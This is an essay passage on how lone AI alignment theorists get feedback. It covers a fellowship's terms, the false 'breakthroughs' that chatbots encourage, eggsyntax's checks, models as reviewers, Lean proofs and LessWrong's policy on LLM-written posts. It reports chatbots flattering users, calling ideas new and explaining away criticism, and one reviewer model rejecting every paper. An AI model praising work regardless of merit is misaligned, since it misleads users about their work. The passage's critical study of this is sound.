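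The terms have changed with the funding. In 2025, Dovetail offered ten weeks at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year and planned to keep some fellows for a year. In 2026, it advertised higher pay of £30 an hour, or £12,000 for ten full-time weeks, but fellows had to live in the UK and finish by mid-August, and the group could offer extensions only if it found more money. Dovetail tells applicants that they will need about six weeks to learn how the basic ideas relate to the research problems, so a fellow without an extension had about four weeks left for research.

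The work is mostly remote, so it might have suited Moehn in Kagoshima, but the residence rule would have excluded him.

Dovetail's future funding is uncertain. Its grant belongs to a research area that David Dalrymple set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). In August 2026, ARIA moved that area into another one, Trust Everything, Everywhere.

Dovetail's approach has now produced a paper. In its 2025 advertisement, Dovetail suggested that a fellow might adapt Richens and colleagues' theorem that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. In an invented example, an experimenter extracts such a model from a robot that is about to press a button ten times. Each press turns on a light with some fixed probability, and the robot can bet that the light will come on at most k times or more than k times. If it bets on "more" whenever k is 5 or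 less and on "at most" whenever k is 6 or more, the experimenter can tell, without looking inside the robot, that it is acting as though the light comes on about 60% of the time.

The original theorem assumed that the agent never chooses at random and can see its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions and also covers less capable agents. Randomising its choices therefore doesn't let an agent do without a world model. Cifuentes joined Dovetail in November 2025 and finished the paper by early February. That is much faster than Altair expects, probably because Cifuentes could start from a published theorem.

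### Company and independence of mind

A shared agenda can save a theorist weeks of searching for a question, but it also gives the leaders power over which questions people ask. Dovetail accepts only projects that fit its research programme. In 2025 it told applicants that extensions would depend partly on how well their interests matched the agenda and how well they fitted the group's culture. According to *About this wiki*, Altair wrote the entire first account of that agenda. A fellow who concluded that theorems about idealised agents won't make AI safer would have to tell the people who decide whether the fellow's funding continues.

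People at Dovetail have still disagreed in public with ideas the group studies. Dovetail's *Our Writings* includes a post arguing that Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is false, and that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are alike. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* (2026) announces a talk by Margot Stakenborg, who argues that AI systems develop similar pictures of the world largely because people train them on similar data. Dovetail had listed a problem from Wentworth's theory among its sample projects, so its leaders evidently tolerate dissent about that theory. A fellow may find it harder to argue that the group's whole approach is mistaken.

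Groups may also favour questions that are easy to state. Dovetail's 2026 advertisement offered one-page descriptions of well-defined mathematical problems. In *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a discussion from 2023, one contributor warned that theorists who focus too much on narrow, concrete problems before they know what they are talking about could produce irrelevant work. Dovetail also takes vaguer projects, where much of the work is finding a mathematical form for an idea.

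But even without a set agenda to follow, Refine's participants didn't develop radically new approaches, at least within three months. People who work alone can also absorb the field's assumptions, since they read the same forum posts as everyone else. And members of a group can't help each other as much if they all choose to study different things, as Altair's first fellows did.

The harm from thinking alike also depends on how many people do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five theorists each have a 5% chance of solving a problem. If their approaches are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%. Suppose instead that they all rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and that each has a 10% chance of success if the assumption is true and none if it is false. Each still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls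 to about 20%. With 20 theorists, sharing the assumption lowers that chance from about 64% to 44%.

So a group of five with a common outlook probably does the field little harm, and the members may gain more from criticising each other's work than the field loses. Shimi's worry is more serious if a few mentors train most of the field's newcomers. AFFINE, which employs Demski according to MATS, has tried another arrangement. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes its first seminar, a residential retreat on finding new frames for alignment, where participants mostly taught one another and could talk to any of several mentors.

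## Language models as critics and the problem of false breakthroughs

Someone who can't join a group like Dovetail can still get feedback on a draft at any hour from a language model. But language models tend to agree with their users and praise their work whatever its merits, which researchers call sycophancy, and a theorist with no colleagues may get no other feedback for months.

In September 2025, the LessWrong user eggsyntax wrote *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* for people who believed they had made an important discovery with the help of a large language model (LLM). Eggsyntax guessed that LLMs had increased the number of people with such beliefs perhaps tenfold. Most had never published peer-reviewed research in the relevant field, which was often physics, mathematics, consciousness or AI.

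### How a conversation turns into a discovery

In an invented example, the theorist whose definitions of "stoppable" failed asks a chatbot whether she should measure stoppability instead of defining it. The chatbot approves and suggests a "lineage score", L = h/n, where n is the number of programs made up of the system and all its descendants, and h is the number of those that have halted. A perfect score is 1.

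Over several evenings, she and the chatbot extend the score to networks of systems, prove a few small theorems and name the result "recursive coherence", two words that Eggsyntax lists among the warning signs. She asks whether the approach is new, and the chatbot says it is. When she admits that she may be fooling herself, it replies that her doubts show how rigorous she is.

But the score fails on the system that defeated her second definition. That system runs for a minute, starts a copy of itself and halts. Once the chain has 100 members, 99 have halted and L is 0.99. The longer the chain continues, the closer its score gets to perfect. She already knew about this system and would have tried it on anybody else's definition. But she had only asked the chatbot to help develop the idea, and in each new answer it took the earlier ones for granted.

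Eggsyntax's other warning signs include a conversation of more than eight turns, a model with its memory switched on, and experts who don't respond. Silence from experts is weak evidence by itself, since they don't comment on most posts, but someone in this position can easily read it as proof that they are closed-minded.

People made similar mistakes before chatbots existed. A commenter on the post once believed they had solved a famous problem in computer science by turning a hard type of logic puzzle into an easy one. They marvelled at how quickly they could solve the easy puzzle, then realised that converting its solution back was as hard as the original problem. The commenter thought the best protection was to try several hard problems and clearly fail at them. A chatbot makes the mistake harder to notice because its replies draw on a great deal of science and seem to agree with the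 user.

### What praise is worth

Suppose that one claimed breakthrough in 1,000 is sound, and that a model praises 99% of sound claims and 90% of unsound ones. Out of a million claims, it praises 990 sound ones and 899,100 unsound ones. The probability that a praised claim is sound is 990 / 900,090, or about 0.11%, compared with 0.10% before the praise.

A stricter critic might pass 80% of sound claims and only 5% of unsound ones. It would pass 800 sound claims and 49,950 unsound ones, so a claim that passed would have about a 1.6% chance of being sound. That is a great improvement, but the chance is still too low to justify announcing a discovery. The same critic is more useful to someone who makes modest claims. If 30% of a careful theorist's conjectures are sound, a conjecture that passes has an 87% chance of being sound, and one that fails has about an 8% chance.

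She can easily spoil the test by opening a new session whenever she dislikes the verdict and ignoring the earlier rejections. If each session has an independent 5% chance of passing an unsound claim, that claim has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 sessions. For a claim that started with a one in 1,000 chance of being sound, at least one pass in 20 sessions raises that chance only to about 0.16%.

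### Eggsyntax's three checks

The first check takes a few minutes. The researcher chooses a strong model they have never discussed the idea with, and opens a session from a new account or with memory and personalisation turned off. They decide in advance how much weight to give the answer. Then they attach a document with the idea and the evidence, and ask for a critical analysis.

Eggsyntax supplies a prompt for asking a language model whether the project is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether this is real research or somebody has been fooled. The model must also give several hypotheses about the project, with a probability for each. The prompt avoids suggesting that the user is the author, because models often reassure authors when they should criticise the work.

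If a new model criticizes the idea, the author will want to show the criticism to the model that helped develop it, but Eggsyntax warns that this earlier model will probably explain the criticism away. The author can ask the new model how to fix the problems, but it may also start agreeing with the author once it has enough clues about what the author wants.

The second check is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could refute it, register the prediction publicly and run the experiment. The third is to write the shortest and clearest possible account, link to the evaluation and the data, and politely ask for feedback. Eggsyntax allows one sentence in this account on why the result matters.

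The second check doesn't suit most alignment theory. Eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics from it and offers no substitute, and a definition of "stoppable" makes no testable predictions. The closest equivalent is probably a set of test cases with the correct verdicts written down in advance. If the theorist had listed the self-copying chain as a clear failure before she started on her score, she would have had to explain its score of 0.99.

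### Objections to the checks

Charlie Steiner thought the second check described only one kind of science. Researchers also explain existing results, build equipment and find simpler theories with the same predictions as the old ones, and they can leave experiments to others. He would ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax mostly agreed but worried that readers who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them. A theorist does need an exception, so Steiner's questions are a better guide for her than the check.

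Another commenter pointed out that a result can be correct and new without mattering to anyone, and a conference reviewer said they often see such results. The commenter who raised the point suggested asking a model which field wants the problem solved, which experts work on it and what each of them would say. Eggsyntax considered importance too subjective for a quick check. That is reasonable, but it means the check leaves out the question on which alignment theorists disagree most.

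Some readers tried the first check on their own writing. One submitted a draft arguing that aging largely results from the body's defenses against cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave it two out of ten for novelty because biologists had studied this trade-off for decades. Eggsyntax decided to stop recommending Gemini.

Another reader had used models to write and repeatedly revise a very long document, and hadn't read the latest version. GPT-5 Pro rated it better than several well-known essays. When the reader instead asked for help filtering out spam from cranks, the model classified the document as a crank's work. An overall verdict that depends so much on the wording of the request is poor evidence of the work's quality.

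### A theory that no expert would answer

TheHyperneticPrince, another LessWrong user, came across the warning signs in 2025 while working on a theory that combined several fields, and saw that their project fit them. They felt "crushed and humiliated". But they believed the AI had only helped organise their reasoning, so they half-convinced themselves that the warning didn't apply and kept working with a constant sense of dread.

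They wrote to experts and never heard back. They also refused to post the theory publicly, in case it was good. Eventually they decided to write it up for peer review, where they thought experts would have to honestly try to evaluate it. They have not said what the reviewers decided, so the theory could be a false breakthrough or a sensible idea that nobody had time to read. They still think warnings like eggsyntax's may discourage some people with good ideas.

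Keeping the theory secret protected it from theft, but also prevented nearly everyone who might have found a mistake from seeing it. TheHyperneticPrince might have got an answer sooner by asking an expert about a single step.

### What models could do by late 2026

The models that eggsyntax recommended are now out of date, and their successors are much better at mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, largely produced by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. So it is no longer safe to dismiss a result just because a model helped produce it. In 2025, eggsyntax had already argued against doing so.

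OpenAI warned that results without a formal, machine-checked proof could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the warning, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but was concerned about the rest.

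Correct results may still be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a formal proof (Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026)).

The release is weaker evidence about a solo theorist's chances than its size suggests. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and said that thousands remained unsolved. Open problems in mathematics also tend to have precise definitions, which alignment theorists are often still looking for. And mathematicians read the manuscripts because OpenAI had published them, an advantage that an unknown theorist with a long machine-written proof lacks. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that if a stranger had emailed him some of the manuscripts, he would probably have deleted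 them.

### Models as reviewers

*Major revision, minor accountability* (Le Guellec et al., 2026) tested four models as reviewers of 200 papers recently published in scientific journals. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended rejecting every paper, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for only minor revisions to most of them. The researchers had inserted a deliberate error into each manuscript, and most reviews missed it.

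A critic that rejects everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything. In Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?*, a mathematician at Monash University recounts that after OpenAI's release she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. But the same model had rejected all 200 published papers. Its verdict would have been more useful if it had identified a false step that she could check.

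Models do better on narrower tasks. She and Wang (2026) built KAPPA, a system that extracts the theorems from a statistics paper, reviews the proofs and tries to prove each theorem formally. It found the known errors in test examples and in several papers whose authors later corrected them.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test on conceptual arguments about alignment. It would be difficult to design, because the testers would first need arguments whose errors everyone agreed on. The evidence is mostly individual experience. Byrnes, for example, finds models' advice on his drafts usually bad but occasionally useful. Another LessWrong user asked a model what a researcher who works on aligning present-day kinds of systems would think of a draft, and reported that the post was now much better but still unpublished.

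A theorist who asks a model to write a proof has to know where to look for mistakes. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models in one 2026 test solved perhaps eight of the problems and also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Models may overstate a theorem they cite, or make the crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation. Human authors tend to make mistakes in the difficult parts of an argument, so a reader who concentrates on those parts could miss the models' mistakes.

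### What a proof checker can settle

Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in the code. A person still has to confirm that the code expresses the claim they care about.

This can go wrong even in prominent work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version didn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But readers could not have relied on the Lean version to confirm the proof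 in the paper.

The theorist's lineage score shows a deeper limit of Lean. She could use Lean to check that L = (n − 1)/n for the self-copying chain, and that L approaches 1 as n grows. Both statements are true and Lean would accept them, but it can't detect that a good measure should give this system a terrible score.

A definition can also be too strict. Suppose she requires a stoppable system to halt within one second of any request, leave no descendants running, and finish every task it has begun. Some tasks take longer than a second, so no system that begins one can meet the definition. She could then prove both that every stoppable system that begins such a task is safe and that every one is dangerous, because no such system exists. To guard against this, she should prove that at least one realistic system satisfies her assumptions.

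Lean doesn't check whether somebody has already published an idea, so researchers need to search for earlier work separately. In 2026, OpenAI presented its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* as progress on long-standing open problems. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

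Models are good at searching for earlier work. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that the keeper of a list of these problems didn't know about. The claim was embarrassing, but this kind of search is useful to a theorist who works alone and may have no colleague able to find such papers.

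One of eggsyntax's commenters advised asking a model to find prior work instead of asking whether an idea is new. Models readily call an idea new, but an extensive search that finds nothing is at least some evidence of novelty. That evidence is weaker when the idea could appear elsewhere under a different name.

### LessWrong's rules on machine-written posts

Theorists who use models also have to follow LessWrong's rules when they post there. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* bars first-time writers from including any AI-written text in their submissions. The moderators have a standard reason for rejecting posts by people who seem to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap".

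*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* changed the rules for established users in 2026. Authors must now put "LLM output" in a labelled block or a collapsible section. This includes anything a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and anything a person wrote that a model substantially revised. Light editing by a model is fine. Authors may also use facts, arguments and examples that they developed with a model's help if they explain them in their own words. Software checks the rest of the post for signs of machine writing, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high.

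The moderators want readers to be able to treat a post as its author's testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, "a model wrote that sentence and I'm not actually that confident" is a poor answer. This matters particularly to solo theorists, who post largely to get such questions and can't learn much from them unless they understand what they have written.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, objected that the rules seemed to cover his own posts. He dictates a draft, has Gemini tidy it and then edits the result. The moderators replied that this process was acceptable. But Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wouldn't let authors skip the labels just by saying they stood by every word, because he had found that even experienced users were bad at judging whether they did.

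### A procedure for one person

A theorist can combine these checks as follows:

1. **Start a fresh session.** She writes one page with the definition, the claims and their purpose, and lists her test cases with the verdicts she expects. She gives the page to a model that has no record of her earlier conversations, without saying that it is hers.
2. **Ask for the strongest objection.** "Find a system that scores above 0.9 and that nobody can stop" is better than "Is this valid?" She works through any counterexample by hand, and keeps a record of every session, including those she didn't like.
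3. **Search for prior work.** She describes the problem without the terms that she and the chatbot invented. "When does a line of self-copying programs die out?" could lead her to branching processes, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century to find out when family lines become extinct. She reads the papers herself, since a model may overstate what they prove.
4. **Check the proofs formally where possible.** She compares the Lean statement with her own, one assumption at a time, and confirms that some realistic system satisfies all the assumptions. If the argument is too informal for Lean, she marks the steps that she can't prove.
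5. **Ask a person.** She sends the page to somebody who works on a neighbouring question, with a summary of the objections she has already answered. She asks whether a system with a high score is one that people could actually stop, because none of the earlier steps can settle that.
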